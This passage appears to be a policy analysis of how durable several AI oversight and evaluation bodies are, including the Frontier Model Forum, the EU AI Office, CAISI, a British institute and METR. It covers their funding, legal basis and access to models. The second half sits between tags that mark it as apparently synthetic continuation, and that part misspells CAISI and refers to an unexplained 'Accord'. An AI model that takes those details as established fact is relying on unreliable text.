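The Frontier Model Forum has the most sources of support, but it doesn't inspect its members. The EU's AI Office has the firmest legal basis because the AI Act has no general expiry date, though the office's budget and enforcement priorities can change. CAISI could do useful technical checks, but its only source of support is a British counterpart, which can't replace CAISI's access to American classified information.

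The British institute can keep publishing when CAISSI doesn't, as long as developers keep supplying their models. The Accord's auditors will not belong to a shared institution. If a company replaces its auditor after a year, the new one may know nothing about the old one's tests unless the company hands over the records.

Donor funding protects METR from a change of president, but Anthropic could still end METR employees' access to the company. A contract that guaranteed access for several years and required Anthropic to publicly announce any early termination would make that less likely.
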